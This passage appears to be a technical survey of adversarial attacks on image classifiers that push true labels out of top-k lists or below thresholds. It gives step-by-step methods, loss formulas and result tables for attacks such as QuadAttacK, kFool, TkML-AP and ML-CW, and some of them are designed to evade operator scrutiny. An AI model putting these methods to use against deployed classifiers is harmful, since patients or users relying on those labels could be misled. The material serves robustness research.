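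In a test on ResNet-50 using 1,000 pictures from a 2017 competition on adversarial attacks, all three losses, with 20 steps each, changed the top label of every picture.

| Loss | Average rank of true label, ℓ∞ budget 16/255 | Average rank, ℓ∞ budget 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Margin | 391.4 | 276.6 |
| Cross-entropy | 752.9 | 629.1 |
| Relative cross-entropy | 1,000.0 | 1,000.0 |

With relative cross-entropy, the true label ranked last of the 1,000 labels for every picture, even with the smaller budget. The attack therefore removed the true label from the top k for every k up to 999, with white-box access and against a model with no defence.

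An attacker can get nearly the same result from ordinary cross-entropy by dividing the logits by a temperature inside the loss, without changing the classifier. A high temperature makes the softmax scores almost equal, so the attack spreads its push evenly over the other labels. The true label's average rank went from 752.9 at a temperature of 1 to 947.5 at 2 and 999.6 at 8.

The margin loss performed worst, but its average rank of 391 is still far from the 2.6 that Zhang and Wu found for the long Carlini–Wagner search. The two experiments used different pictures, and only the earlier one had chosen targets. Even so, the gap suggests that the true label stays near the top mainly because the Carlini–Wagner attack looks for the smallest perturbation, and less because it uses a margin. (Zhang and colleagues' figures for the margin loss are inconsistent. It is about 390 in most of their tests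 but 55.5 in the one on temperature. Either number supports the same conclusion.)

The attacks that pushed the true label further down the ranking also kept it further down when the attacked pictures were changed afterwards. After Zhang and colleagues doubled the brightness, the label's average rank was 216 for the margin loss, 489 for cross-entropy and 898 for relative cross-entropy. Random noise moved the label further back up, to average ranks of 33, 71 and 201.

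### Transfer to other models

An attacker without access to the target classifier can compute the perturbation on a different model, the surrogate, and hope that it also works on the target. Zhang and colleagues used ResNet-50 as the surrogate and tested the altered pictures on other networks. Each cell below gives the share of pictures whose top label was wrong, followed by the average rank of the true label.

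| Attacked model | Margin | Cross-entropy | Relative cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 76.5%, rank 14.8 | 75.4%, rank 34.2 | 75.8%, rank 72.1 |
| ResNet-152 | 85.6%, rank 24.2 | 85.2%, rank 61.2 | 85.6%, rank 144.8 |
| Inception-v3 | 34.6%, rank 5.5 | 34.8%, rank 7.5 | 36.8%, rank 13.4 |

The three losses perform similarly when only the top label is considered, but on DenseNet-121 relative cross-entropy pushed the true label almost five times as far down the list, on average, as the margin loss did. Adding three standard techniques for better transfer (momentum, random changes to the picture and smoothed gradients) raised the success rates on DenseNet-121 to between 98.1% and 99.3%, with average ranks of 77.8, 220.9 and 482.6.

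These results contradicted a common view that attacks that are stronger on the surrogate transfer less well. Researchers had based this view on the finding that single-step FGSM transferred better than its repeated version. Zhang and colleagues found that the repeated version transferred better than FGSM once it had enough steps.

Pushing the true label further down the ranking can slow an attack slightly. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, relative cross-entropy changed the top label of a VGG-19 network in 96.1% of cases, compared with 98.4% for the margin loss, but it moved the true label to an average rank of 6.8 rather than 5.0.

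### Dictating the whole list

Zhang and Wu's answer to true labels that linger near the top was a replacement attack that fixes the whole top-k list and its order. The attacker picks k wrong labels t₁ to t_k, and the altered picture has to satisfy

z_{t₁} > z_{t₂} > … > z_{t_k} > z_j for every label j that is not on the list.

The true label is not one of the k target labels, so it has to rank below all of them. The replacement attack by Reza and colleagues lets the target labels appear in any order and needs only the scores the classifier returns.

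Zhang and Wu first extended the Carlini–Wagner loss to k labels, as a baseline. Their main method, adversarial distillation, gives the attacker a complete set of scores to imitate. It works in three steps:

1. Assign invented logits to the chosen labels, starting at 10 and falling by 0.3 for each place on the list.
2. Assign every other label a logit between about −1 and 1. The value depends on how similar its name is to the names of the chosen labels, according to a standard set of word vectors.
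3. Turn these logits into softmax scores, then search for a small perturbation that brings the classifier's scores close to them. The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

If all the other logits are zero, the scores for a list of five in a 1,000-label classifier are about 0.33, 0.24, 0.18, 0.13 and 0.10. The remaining 995 labels, including the true one, have scores that add up to about 0.015. Unlike the Carlini–Wagner loss, this objective specifies a low score for the true label.

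The next table gives the results on ResNet-50 with randomly chosen lists and the long search.

| k | Extended Carlini–Wagner: success | Average ℓ2 size | Adversarial distillation: success | Average ℓ2 size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0.52 | 100% | 0.47 |
| 2 | 100% | 0.91 | 100% | 0.70 |
| 5 | 100% | 2.16 | 100% | 1.35 |
| 10 | 64.5% | 5.99 | 98.4% | 3.45 |

Adversarial distillation needed a perturbation about seven times larger to dictate ten labels than to dictate one. Success on longer lists depended heavily on computing effort. With the short search, adversarial distillation's success rate fell to 80.7% at k = 5 and 0.16% at k = 10. From k = 20 on, both methods largely failed even with the long search.

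### QuadAttacK

Paniagua, Grainger and Wu (2023), in *QuadAttacK*, criticised the extended Carlini–Wagner loss and adversarial distillation for disturbing parts of the order that are already right. Suppose there are five labels, the attacker wants the list 2, 3, 1 at the top, and the current ranking is 4, 2, 3, 5, 1. Labels 2, 3 and 1 are already in the right order, and only labels 4 and 5 are in the way. The extended Carlini–Wagner loss raises labels 2, 3 and 1 without protecting their order, so the next step may produce 1, 3, 2. Adversarial distillation has a similar flaw, and it also imposes an order on labels that are not on the list.

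QuadAttacK enforces the inequalities directly, which is possible because the classifier's last layer is linear. The earlier layers turn the picture into a list of numbers, the feature vector, and each logit is a weighted sum of those numbers plus a constant. The four inequalities in the example, z₂ > z₃, z₃ > z₁, z₁ > z₄ and z₁ > z₅, are therefore linear conditions on the feature vector. Finding the nearest feature vector that meets them all is a quadratic program, a type of problem standard software solves reliably.

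The attack then alternates between solving the quadratic program for the current picture and changing the picture slightly to move its feature vector towards the solution, while keeping the perturbation small. The second step is harder because the earlier layers are not linear and there may be no small change to the picture that produces the desired features.

Paniagua and colleagues tested QuadAttacK on two convolutional networks and two vision transformers, ViT-B and DeiT-S. The table shows the average success rate after 60 steps, with the average ℓ2 size of the successful perturbations in brackets.

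| k | ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 | ViT-B | DeiT-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.8% (5.06) | 99.6% (4.63) | 84.8% (5.08) | 97.8% (3.76) |
| 15 | 94.0% (6.44) | 98.5% (6.18) | 70.6% (6.28) | 93.1% (5.55) |
| 20 | 25.5% (7.74) | 91.8% (7.80) | 59.6% (8.65) | 75.0% (7.04) |

With the same 60 steps, adversarial distillation had a success rate of 10.0% on ResNet-50 at k = 10 and never succeeded at k = 15 or 20. This comparison favours QuadAttacK, whose steps take longer because each one solves a quadratic program. On ResNet-50 it ran 2.47 steps per second, against 32.02 for adversarial distillation, so 60 of its steps take as long as almost 780 of the other method's. In Zhang and Wu's earlier test, adversarial distillation reached 98.4% at k = 10 with 9,000 steps. QuadAttacK still seems to find smaller perturbations. With 540 steps, which take about as long as 7,000 steps of adversarial distillation,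 it succeeded on 99.9% of pictures with an average perturbation size of 1.94, compared with 3.45 in the earlier test. Its perturbations transfer poorly to other networks because they depend on the features of the network they were made for.

The main follow-up is RisingAttacK, introduced in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Formed by Iteratively Learning Linear Combinations* (Paniagua, Savadikar and Wu, 2025), which handles lists of up to 30 labels. At each step, it approximates the whole network by a linear function near the current picture and solves for the pixels directly, rather than going through the feature vector. It outperformed QuadAttacK at every list length from 1 to 30 on a measure that combines success rate and perturbation size. The test again used ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and vision transformers from 2021 or earlier, so the results don't show how hard it is to make a current classifier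 output a chosen list.

The same paper gives 8/255, or about 0.031, as the usual ℓ∞ limit for a perturbation that people can't see. QuadAttacK's successful perturbations at k = 20 averaged between 0.071 and 0.094, two to three times that limit.

### More than removal needs

An ordered attack, which forces a chosen list of labels into the top k in order, also removes the true label if the list leaves it out. Removing the true label rarely produces the chosen list, because a 1,000-label classifier has almost 10¹⁵ ordered top-five lists without that label (999 × 998 × 997 × 996 × 995), and any of them counts as removal. The smallest perturbation that removes the label is therefore never larger than the smallest one that produces a given list without it, and is usually smaller.

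The perturbation size an ordered attack needs depends heavily on which labels it targets. When Zhang and Wu targeted the five wrong labels that ResNet-50 already scored highest, adversarial distillation with the long search needed an average ℓ2 size of 0.65, compared with 1.47 for the five labels with the lowest scores. An attacker who only wants to remove the true label can let the easiest labels move up in any order. Tursynbek and colleagues' kFool searches for such a removal directly. The success rates and sizes for ordered attacks therefore show that removal is possible at a given perturbation size, but they overstate the size it requires.

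Whether the order is worth its drawbacks depends on who reads the list. Paniagua and colleagues give the example of a tool that rates cancer risk on seven levels. To delay a patient's treatment, an attacker replaces "very high" with "moderate, low, minimal", a sequence that looks plausible to a doctor. They contrast this with an unordered attack that yields "low, very high, minimal", which might arouse suspicion. But that list still contains the true label, "very high". An unordered attack that replaced it with the same three labels would, at worst, produce a list such as "minimal, moderate, low".

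An ordered attack, which dictates the top k labels and their order, guarantees only that the true label ranks below them. QuadAttacK's constraints only require the true label to score at least slightly below the last dictated label. An attack that dictates the top five can therefore leave the true label in sixth place, and an operator who reports ten labels would still show it.

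## Removing labels from the top k with full access to the model

With white-box access, an attacker can search directly for a perturbation that makes k other labels, no matter which, score higher than the true one. This perturbation is usually larger than one that only changes the top label.

### Crossing several boundaries at once

A picture is a point in a space with one dimension for each of its colour values. The points where the true label A and another label B have the same logit form a boundary in this space, and crossing it changes which of the two ranks higher. In a 1,000-label classifier, A has 999 such boundaries, one with each other label. A top-label attack has to cross one of them, but a single perturbation has to cross k of them to remove A from the top k.

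Suppose that k is 2, that the boundaries with labels B and C are flat, and that the picture is at the same distance d from both. Let u_B and u_C be arrows of length one that point from the picture straight at the two boundaries (their normals), and let θ be the angle between the arrows. A perturbation v reaches both boundaries if

u_B · v ≥ d and u_C · v ≥ d

Adding the two conditions gives (u_B + u_C) · v ≥ 2d. A dot product is never larger than the product of the two lengths, and u_B + u_C has length 2cos(θ/2). The length of v is therefore at least

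2d / (2cos(θ/2)) = d / cos(θ/2)

The attacker achieves this minimum by moving the picture along the bisector of the angle to a three-way tie. Going even slightly further removes A from the top two.

| Angle between the normals | Smallest perturbation that reaches both boundaries |
|---|---|
| 0° | d |
| 60° | 1.15d |
| 90° | 1.41d |
| 120° | 2d |
| 170° | 11.5d |
| 180° | none exists |

At 180°, the picture lies in a strip between two parallel boundaries, so moving it towards one moves it away from the other. B and C can therefore never both outrank A, and the attacker has to raise another label above A.

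The angle depends on how the logits respond to the pixels. The fastest way to raise B or C relative to A is to follow the gradient of its logit minus the gradient of A's. Both directions include lowering A, which brings the picture closer to all of A's boundaries. In an idealised classifier whose logits have equally long gradients at right angles to each other, any two normals are 60° apart. If k boundaries are all at distance d, the smallest perturbation that reaches them all has length d√(2k/(k+1)). This is 1.29d for k = 5 and stays below √2d, or about 1.41d, for any k. Removing A from the top k would then take only a slightly larger perturbation than changing the top label.

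Some boundaries are much further away than others, and the attacker has to decide which ones to cross. A 1,000-label classifier has about eight trillion possible sets of five labels, so attacks rely on shortcuts.

### DeepFool

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, solved the simpler problem of crossing the nearest boundary. For another label i, let wᵢ be the gradient of zᵢ − z_A, where z is a logit. If the boundary is flat, its distance from the picture is

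dᵢ = (z_A − zᵢ) / ‖wᵢ‖

and the shortest way to reach it is to move that distance in the direction of wᵢ. The boundaries of a neural network curve, so DeepFool treats them as flat only near the current picture and repeats the calculation:

1. Compute the distance and direction of A's boundary with every other label.
2. Move the picture to the nearest boundary.
3. Stop if the top label has changed. Otherwise, return to the first step with the altered picture.

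At the end, DeepFool enlarges the total perturbation by 2% to push the picture over the boundary. The method is greedy and doesn't guarantee the smallest perturbation, but it found much smaller ones than FGSM. On CaffeNet, an early ImageNet network, the perturbation's ℓ2 norm averaged 0.27% of the picture's, compared with 3.5% for FGSM, even though FGSM changed only 90% of the top labels.

DeepFool stops just past the nearest boundary, where only one label scores higher than the true one. The true label is then second, so a top-k list with k = 2 or more still contains it.

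### kFool

Tursynbek and colleagues adapted DeepFool to label removal. Their attack, kFool, moves towards k boundaries at the same time:

1. Take the k labels with the highest logits, leaving out the true label A.
2. For each of them, compute the distance dᵢ to its boundary with A and the arrow of length one, uᵢ = wᵢ/‖wᵢ‖, that points towards it.
3. Add up the distances to get D, and add up the arrows to get s.
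4. Move the picture by (D/‖s‖²) · s.
5. Stop if A is no longer in the top k. Otherwise, repeat with the altered picture.

With two boundaries, s bisects the angle between the arrows. If both boundaries are at distance d, the step has length d/cos(θ/2), the minimum derived above.

Tursynbek and colleagues describe the chosen boundaries as the k nearest, but their algorithm picks the labels with the highest logits. Those labels may not have the nearest boundaries, because a label with a lower logit can have a closer boundary if its logit rises steeply. DeepFool avoids this by comparing distances.

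kFool's step can fail when the boundaries are at different distances. Suppose k is 2, the two normals are at right angles, and the picture is 1 away from its boundary with B and 3 away from its boundary with C. In a drawing, the picture is at the point (1, 3) and the boundaries are the two axes. The distances add up to 4, the summed arrow is (−1, −1), and its squared length is 2, so the step is

(4/2) · (−1, −1) = (−2, −2)

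The picture lands at (−1, 1). It has crossed the boundary with B but is still 1 short of the boundary with C, so A ranks second and remains on the list. The smallest sufficient perturbation is (−1, −3), with length 3.16.

Repeating the step wouldn't help if the boundaries were exactly flat. kFool's formula counts the distance to a boundary as negative once the picture has crossed it, so the total is now 1 − 1 = 0 and the next step has length zero. In a real network the boundaries curve, and the total is rarely exactly zero. The formula uses the total's absolute value, so any nonzero total moves the picture further forward. If the picture kept moving along the diagonal, it would reach the second boundary after a total perturbation of (−3, −3), whose length of 4.24 is about a third more than necessary.

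For flat boundaries, an attacker could find the smallest perturbation exactly by solving a quadratic program, as QuadAttacK does for feature vectors. kFool instead uses a less precise formula that is quick to compute.

### How often kFool succeeds and how much it changes

Tursynbek and colleagues tested kFool on small networks for MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10, and on ResNet-18 for ImageNet. They treated each classifier's top prediction for the unaltered picture as the true label. The table gives the results on MNIST.

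| Attack | Removed from top 2 | Removed from top 3 | Removed from top 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| FGSM | 43.0% | 22.1% | 6.2% |
| kFool, k = 3 | 99.9% | 99.9% | 9.4% |
| kFool, k = 5 | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.8% |

DeepFool changed the top label of every picture but never removed the true label from the top two. kFool also stops as soon as it reaches its goal. When set to remove the true label from the top three, it pushed that label out of the top five in only 9.4% of cases on MNIST and 5.0% on CIFAR-10.

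The next table compares perturbation sizes, measured as the average ratio of the perturbation's ℓ2 norm to the picture's. For a fair comparison with FGSM, Tursynbek and colleagues used the versions of DeepFool and kFool that minimise the ℓ∞ norm. They set FGSM's budget high enough to change 90% of the top labels.

| Dataset | k for kFool | DeepFool | kFool | FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 3 | 0.3277 | 0.6659 | 0.5598 |
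| CIFAR-10 | 3 | 0.0122 | 0.0279 | 0.3536 |
| ImageNet | 5 | 0.0024 | 0.0061 | 0.0095 |

Removing a label from the top k took a perturbation 2.0 to 2.5 times as large as the one DeepFool needed to change the top label. The perturbation was only 0.6% of the image's norm on ImageNet, but two thirds of it on MNIST.

Part of this extra size comes from kFool itself. Tursynbek and colleagues also compared the ℓ2 version of kFool with a top-k version of PGD and with the top-k Carlini–Wagner attack, which uses Zhang and Wu's extended loss. The table shows the results on ImageNet with k = 5.

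| Attack | True label removed | Relative ℓ2 size | Time per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k Carlini–Wagner | 99.9% | 0.0022 | 33.3 seconds |
| Top-k PGD | 99% | 0.07 | 0.68 seconds |
| kFool | 99.8% | 0.0043 | 0.68 seconds |

kFool was about 49 times as fast as the Carlini–Wagner attack, but its perturbations were almost twice as large. The extended Carlini–Wagner loss dictates an ordered list, which is harder than removal, so the smallest perturbation for removal can't average more than about 0.0022. kFool is therefore a quick way to remove a label but overstates how robust a classifier is.

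Developers can make removal harder with adversarial training, which means training the classifier on attacked pictures with the correct labels. Tursynbek and colleagues ran kFool with k = 5 on ImageNet models adversarially trained at several strengths. The training used only top-label attacks, but kFool still needed larger perturbations against these models. This makes sense because a removal has to cross at least as many boundaries as a top-label attack, so moving the nearest boundary further away should make removal harder too. But kFool's perturbations aren't the smallest possible, so the test doesn't show how much the minimum grew.

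### One perturbation for most pictures

Speed matters most when an attack has to run thousands of times, as in the search for a universal perturbation. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) showed that a single small perturbation can change the top label of most natural pictures. The attacker needs white-box access only to compute the perturbation, and can then add it to any new picture.

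Tursynbek and colleagues extended this idea to label removal by replacing DeepFool with kFool inside the original procedure. They call the result a top-k universal adversarial perturbation, or kUAP. The search works as follows:

1. Start with a perturbation v of zero.
2. Add v to the next training picture. If the true label is still in the top k, run kFool on the altered picture and add its perturbation to v.
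3. Cut back any value in v that exceeds the budget.
4. Go through the training pictures again and again until v removes the true label from the desired share of them.

The search used 10,000 ImageNet pictures and the test used 40,000 others, with k = 3 and an ℓ∞ budget of 10/255. "UAP" in the table stands for the original universal perturbation.

| Network | Top label changed, UAP | Top label changed, kUAP | Removed from top 3, UAP | Removed from top 3, kUAP |
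|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 77.3% | 77.9% | 66.0% | 67.2% |
| VGG-16 | 79.1% | 82.3% | 68.8% | 73.2% |
| MobileNetV2 | 88.5% | 91.5% | 80.3% | 85.5% |

The original universal perturbation already removed the true label from the top three in at least 66% of the pictures, although its search is designed only to change the top label. DeepFool, which that search uses, almost never does this when applied to one picture at a time. The difference is probably because a universal perturbation isn't fitted to any one picture and pushes many of them well past their nearest boundary. kUAP therefore had less room to improve on the original's rate, and raised it by between 1.2 and 5.2 percentage points.

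A kUAP works much less well on networks other than the one it was computed for. When tested on the other two of the three networks, the perturbations removed only between 15.0% and 42.1% of true labels from the top three. The perturbation for MobileNetV2 was the most effective on its own network, but removed only 24.7% of the labels on ResNet-18 and 15.0% on VGG-16.

### Pictures with several true labels

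kFool assumes that each picture has one true label. Hu, Ke and colleagues (2021), in *TkML-AP*, developed an attack for multi-label classifiers that tries to remove all the true labels from the top k. With Y as the set of true labels, fⱼ as the score of label j and f_[k+1] as the (k+1)-th highest score, the altered picture has to satisfy

max_{j∈Y} fⱼ ≤ f_[k+1]

The attack minimises the size of the perturbation v plus a penalty for missing this condition:

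(β/2)‖v‖² + max(0, max_{j∈Y} fⱼ − f_[k+1])

The number β sets how much the size counts. Suppose a picture has the true labels person and dog, k is 2, and the classifier gives these sigmoid scores: person 0.9, dog 0.8, cow 0.5, horse 0.4, sheep 0.2 and cat 0.1. The third-highest score is 0.5, so the penalty is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4.

This penalty is awkward to minimise because it depends on only two scores at a time, and the label in third place can change at every step. Hu and colleagues therefore replace it with the average of the m − k largest gaps between the highest-scoring true label and the others, where m is the total number of labels. In the example, these gaps are 0.4, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8, and their average is 0.6. The original penalty is the smallest of these four gaps, so it can't exceed their average, and lowering the average also limits the penalty.

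An attacker can compute the average without sorting the scores. If tⱼ is the gap for label j, the average of the m − k largest gaps is the lowest value that

λ + (1/(m − k)) Σⱼ max(0, tⱼ − λ)

takes as λ varies. In the example, λ = 0.4 gives 0.4 + (0.1 + 0.3 + 0.4)/4 = 0.6. The attack adjusts v and λ together by gradient descent. Each step lowers the highest-scoring true label and slightly raises many low-ranked labels, instead of raising only the closest competitor. The average usually stays above zero after the true labels have left the list, so the attack checks the list after each step and stops once it succeeds.

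Hu and colleagues tested the attack on 1,000 pictures each from PASCAL VOC 2012, which averages 1.43 true labels per picture, and MS COCO 2014, which averages 3.67 and has 80 classes. For comparison, they adapted kFool, which expects a single true label, by using each picture's highest-scoring true label. Each cell below gives the success rate, then the average size of the successful perturbations (the ℓ2 norm divided by the number of pixels, in hundredths).

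| k | kFool, VOC | TkML-AP, VOC | kFool, COCO | TkML-AP, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 93.7%, size 1.64 | 99.6%, size 0.51 | 61.4%, size 5.49 | 100%, size 0.49 |
| 5 | 93.5%, size 2.39 | 99.3%, size 0.56 | 65.2%, size 9.91 | 100%, size 0.53 |
| 10 | 88.7%, size 4.88 | 98.3%, size 0.63 | 68.1%, size 16.44 | 100%, size 0.59 |

TkML-AP removed the labels more often than kFool and with much smaller perturbations. The gap was widest on COCO, probably because its images have more true labels. kFool raises the scores of labels that compete with the highest-scoring true label, and on COCO these often include other true labels.

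TkML-AP needed perturbations only about a fifth larger to remove the labels from the top ten than from the top three. But an attacker still has to know how long the list is. When Hu and colleagues ran the attack with k = 3 and checked the top five, the success rate fell from 99.6% to 3.6% on VOC and from 100% to 26.5% on COCO. For the top ten, it fell to 0.3% on VOC and 3.9% on COCO. An attacker who is unsure of the length could target the longest likely list, which these results suggest would require only a slightly larger perturbation.

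The universal version of TkML-AP finds a single perturbation by minimising the average loss over a training set. Hu and colleagues computed the perturbation from 3,000 COCO pictures and tested it on another 1,000. With k = 3, it succeeded on 80.5% of the test pictures, compared with 73.2% for kUAP, and was less than a third as large as kUAP's. However, it was about 33 times as large as the average perturbation when TkML-AP attacked each picture separately.

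### How to count a partial success

For pictures with several true labels, Hu and colleagues count an attack as successful if it brings a consistency score to 0. The score is 1 if the top-k list contains every true label or only true labels, and 0 otherwise.

Su, Wu and Zhu object in *Multi-label Adversarial Attack with New Measures and Self-paced Constraint Weighting* that this definition treats very different outcomes alike. Suppose the true labels are 2, 3 and 4. An attacked top-three list of 1, 2, 3 has lost one true label, and a list of 4, 5, 6 has lost two. Both lists get a consistency score of 0, so both count as complete successes.

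Their alternative measures how much of the overlap between the true labels and the list survives the attack:

failure = (number of true labels in the list) / min(number of true labels, k)

This gives 2/3 for the first list and 1/3 for the second. Su and colleagues base the measure on the Jaccard index, which compares two sets. The usual index divides by the number of labels in either set, and would give 1/2 and 1/5. Su and colleagues subtract the average failure from 1 to get a soft success rate.

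The published success rates for TkML-AP probably don't have the flaw that Su and colleagues describe. If the ordinary success rate followed the written definition, the soft rate could never exceed it, because any picture that fails under the consistency score also gets a soft success of zero. Yet the soft rate is almost always higher in Su and colleagues' results. For kFool on COCO with k = 3, it is 83.2%, against an ordinary rate of 60.8%. The ordinary rate must therefore count a picture as a success only if all its true labels dropped off the list. Hu and colleagues reported 61.4% for the same kind of test, so they probably counted the same way.

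kFool failed to clear the list in 39.2% of the COCO pictures, but the strict and soft rates together imply that it still removed 57% of the overlap in those pictures on average.

Su and colleagues also built an attack around their measure. It gives each true label its own condition and a slack variable, which measures how far the label is from meeting that condition. The search gives less weight to labels with a large slack, so that one that is hard to remove doesn't hinder the removal of the others. With k = 10, this raised the rate of complete removal on VOC from 87.9% for TkML-AP to 91.4%, with perturbations of the same size. On Open Images, which has 9,605 classes, the rate rose from 94.7% to 99.5%. With k = 3, the gains were below three percentage points on all four datasets tested.

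But counting labels gives each one equal importance, which can work against an attacker who cares about one in particular. In an example from Su and colleagues, an attack tries to lower the scores for a picture's three true labels, person, motorbike and boat, each below 0.5. With equal weights, the scores end at 0.62, 0.55 and 0.38. Cutting the weight for "person" to a tenth changes them to 0.87, 0.39 and 0.37. The second attack suppresses two labels instead of one, but it makes the person easier to detect.

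### Removing one label and keeping the others

Sun, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *When Measures are Unreliable*, designed an attack for this kind of selective removal. They argue that an operator may notice an attack if all the true labels disappear from the top k, because measures such as precision at k (the share of the top k labels that are true) drop sharply. Their attack, TkMIA, removes only chosen labels and replaces them with other true ones.

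Suppose a picture shows a cat, a table and a chair, and the top-two list is "cat, table". If the attack changes the list to "table, chair", it has removed "cat", but precision at 2 is still 100%. By both success measures described above, the attack would be a complete failure, because the list contains only true labels, which makes the consistency score 1, and it overlaps with the true labels as much as a list of two can.

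With S as the set of labels to remove, TkMIA minimises

(α/2)‖v‖² + max(0, max_{s∈S} f_s − f_[k+1]) + max(0, f_[k] − min_{y∈Y∖S} f_y)

The second term is TkML-AP's penalty, applied only to the chosen labels. The third pushes the remaining true labels up into the top k. Like Hu and colleagues, Sun and colleagues replace both penalties with averages that are easier to minimise.

The table shows their results for removing "person" from COCO pictures. They adapted the other attacks to aim only at that label.

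| k | Attack | "Person" removed | Fall in precision at k | Average ℓ2 size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | kFool | 65.4% | 0.264 | 3.06 |
| 3 | TkML-AP | 100% | 0.447 | 1.58 |
| 3 | TkMIA | 100% | 0.107 | 1.23 |
| 10 | kFool | 59.8% | 0.193 | 4.89 |
| 10 | TkML-AP | 98.8% | 0.465 | 2.40 |
| 10 | TkMIA | 100% | 0.071 | 1.49 |

Precision fell about three quarters less under TkMIA than under TkML-AP at k = 3, and the reduction was even larger at k = 10. TkML-AP's fall of 0.465 at k = 10 means that the top 10 lost an average of 4.65 true labels, more than three of them in addition to "person". Under TkMIA, the top 10 lost less than one true label on average. TkMIA also needed the smallest perturbations, perhaps because it is easier to raise the scores of labels that are really in the picture than those of wrong ones.

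These tests favour TkMIA, since Sun and colleagues used only pictures with enough true labels to fill the list after the removal. A picture needed at least four true labels for a removal from the top three, and at least eleven for a removal from the top ten. Few COCO pictures have eleven, and the percentages reported for k = 10 are consistent with a sample of 82. TkMIA's advantage also shrank in a harder test with k = 5, in which they picked five true labels at random and required the attack to remove at least two. Precision fell by 0.115 for TkMIA and 0.154 for TkML-AP in that test.

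An operator can compute precision only for pictures whose correct labels are known. In a service that labels its users' own photographs, usually nobody has checked the labels, so even an attack that removes every true label might not show up in the operator's statistics. Keeping some correct labels in the list, as TkMIA does, matters more when someone audits a labelled sample, or looks at the list and would notice that all of it is wrong.

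## Pushing a label's score below its threshold

A multi-label classifier with sigmoid scores compares each label's score with a threshold, which can differ between labels. To hide "person", an attacker only has to bring that label's score below its threshold. No other label has to take its place, so the attack has to cross only one boundary, while kFool has to cross k. The hard part is usually keeping the rest of the list unchanged, because a perturbation that lowers one score tends to move others too.

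### How far the score has to fall

An attack changes a sigmoid score p by changing its logit, z = ln(p / (1 − p)). A threshold of 0.5 corresponds to a logit of 0 and a threshold of 0.3 to a logit of −0.85.

| Score before the attack | Logit | Drop needed for a threshold of 0.5 | Drop needed for a threshold of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 1.39 | 1.39 | 2.23 |
| 0.95 | 2.94 | 2.94 | 3.79 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 4.60 | 5.44 |

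For a label that starts at a score of 0.95, lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 makes the required drop in logit 29% larger. If the logit responds linearly to the pixels, the smallest sufficient perturbation also grows by 29%. Near one, a small change in score requires a large change in logit. Going from 0.99 to 0.95 takes a drop of 1.65, more than half the drop from 0.95 to 0.5.

### Suppressing one label and keeping the others

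Song, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-Label Adversarial Perturbations*, let the attacker name one set of labels to change and another to keep. Suppose the attacker wants to hide label a, keep every other label that is on the list (the set P), and keep every absent label (the set N) off it. With f for a label's score and t for its threshold, their approach minimises

‖v‖ + λ · [ max(0, f_a − t_a) + Σ_{b∈P} max(0, t_b − f_b) + Σ_{c∈N} max(0, f_c − t_c) ]

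Each max(0, …) term is a hinge loss, which is zero once its condition holds. λ sets how much the conditions count compared with the size of the perturbation v.

Suppose all thresholds are 0.5 and the classifier gives "person" 0.95, "dog" 0.80 and "cow" 0.10. At the start, only the first term is positive, at 0.45. If a perturbation lowers "person" to 0.45 and "dog" to 0.40, the first term is zero but the second is 0.10, so the attack continues until "dog" is back above 0.5.

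Song and colleagues call this attack ML-CW because it adapts the Carlini–Wagner attack to several labels. They also built two ranking attacks, Rank I and Rank II, which an attacker can use without knowing the thresholds. To test all three, they retrained Inception-v3, a convolutional network, with sigmoid outputs for the 20 labels of PASCAL VOC 2007 and set every threshold to 0.5. In one test, the attacks had to remove "person", the most common label, from the predictions for 100 pictures that contained at least one other label. In another, they had to add "sheep", the rarest, to the predictions for 100 pictures without sheep. The other 19 labels had to stay unchanged, which makes 1,900 decisions per test.

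| Attack | Aim | Success rate | Typical change per colour value (out of 255) | Other decisions changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ML-CW | remove "person" | 93% | 1.57 | 6 |
| Rank I | remove "person" | 2% | 0.14 | 22 |
| Rank II | remove "person" | 100% | 5.21 | 0 |
| ML-CW | add "sheep" | 92% | 1.93 | 6 |
| Rank I | add "sheep" | 17% | 3.04 | 8 |
| Rank II | add "sheep" | 85% | 3.49 | 35 |

Rank I almost always failed to remove "person" because its loss contains no threshold. The loss is above zero only when a label that should be absent outranks one that should be present. If the classifier gives a picture 0.99 for "bottle", the only label that should stay, and 0.98 for "person", the ranking is already correct. The loss is zero, so the attack doesn't change the picture and "person" stays at 0.98. This also explains why Rank I's perturbations were so small.

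Rank II also requires "person" to rank below every label that was absent from the start. A VOC picture usually has well over a dozen absent labels, most with scores near zero, so this pushes "person" far below 0.5, but it takes a perturbation more than three times as large as ML-CW's. Rank II works less well for adding "sheep", because it has to lift "sheep" above only the picture's few true labels, and "sheep" can outrank them while its own score is still below 0.5.

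ML-CW's hinge loss doesn't reward lowering a score further once it is below the threshold, and most of its scores for "person" ended just under 0.5. A small change to the picture could therefore push them back above it. When Song and colleagues saved the attacked pictures as JPEG files, which discards fine detail, the scores moved back towards their original values under both ML-CW and Rank II. An attacker can add a safety margin by replacing t_a with a lower number, but this requires a larger perturbation.

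### Labels that rise and fall together

A classifier learns which labels tend to appear together, and an attack on one label often changes the scores of the labels that appear with it. In *Champagne Taste on a Beer Budget*, van Thiel measured this by attacking one label at a time and recording the average change in the scores of all the others. The scores of labels that often appeared together in the training data tended to move in the same direction. For the Query2Label classifier, the pattern was similar on pictures from a different dataset. An attacker with white-box access can therefore measure these links without the training data.

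*Semantic-Aware Multi-Label Adversarial Attacks* (Mahmood and Elhamifar, 2024) shows how the links between labels can reveal an attack. In its example, an attack switched off "bicycle" but left "vehicle" and "wheeled vehicle" on at every budget below 0.2, although the picture contained no other vehicle. At budgets above 0.125, it also changed the decision for "person", which was not a target. An operator who sees "vehicle" without any particular vehicle, or "car" without "vehicle", has reason to suspect an attack. This matters for services such as Rekognition that return general labels along with specific ones.

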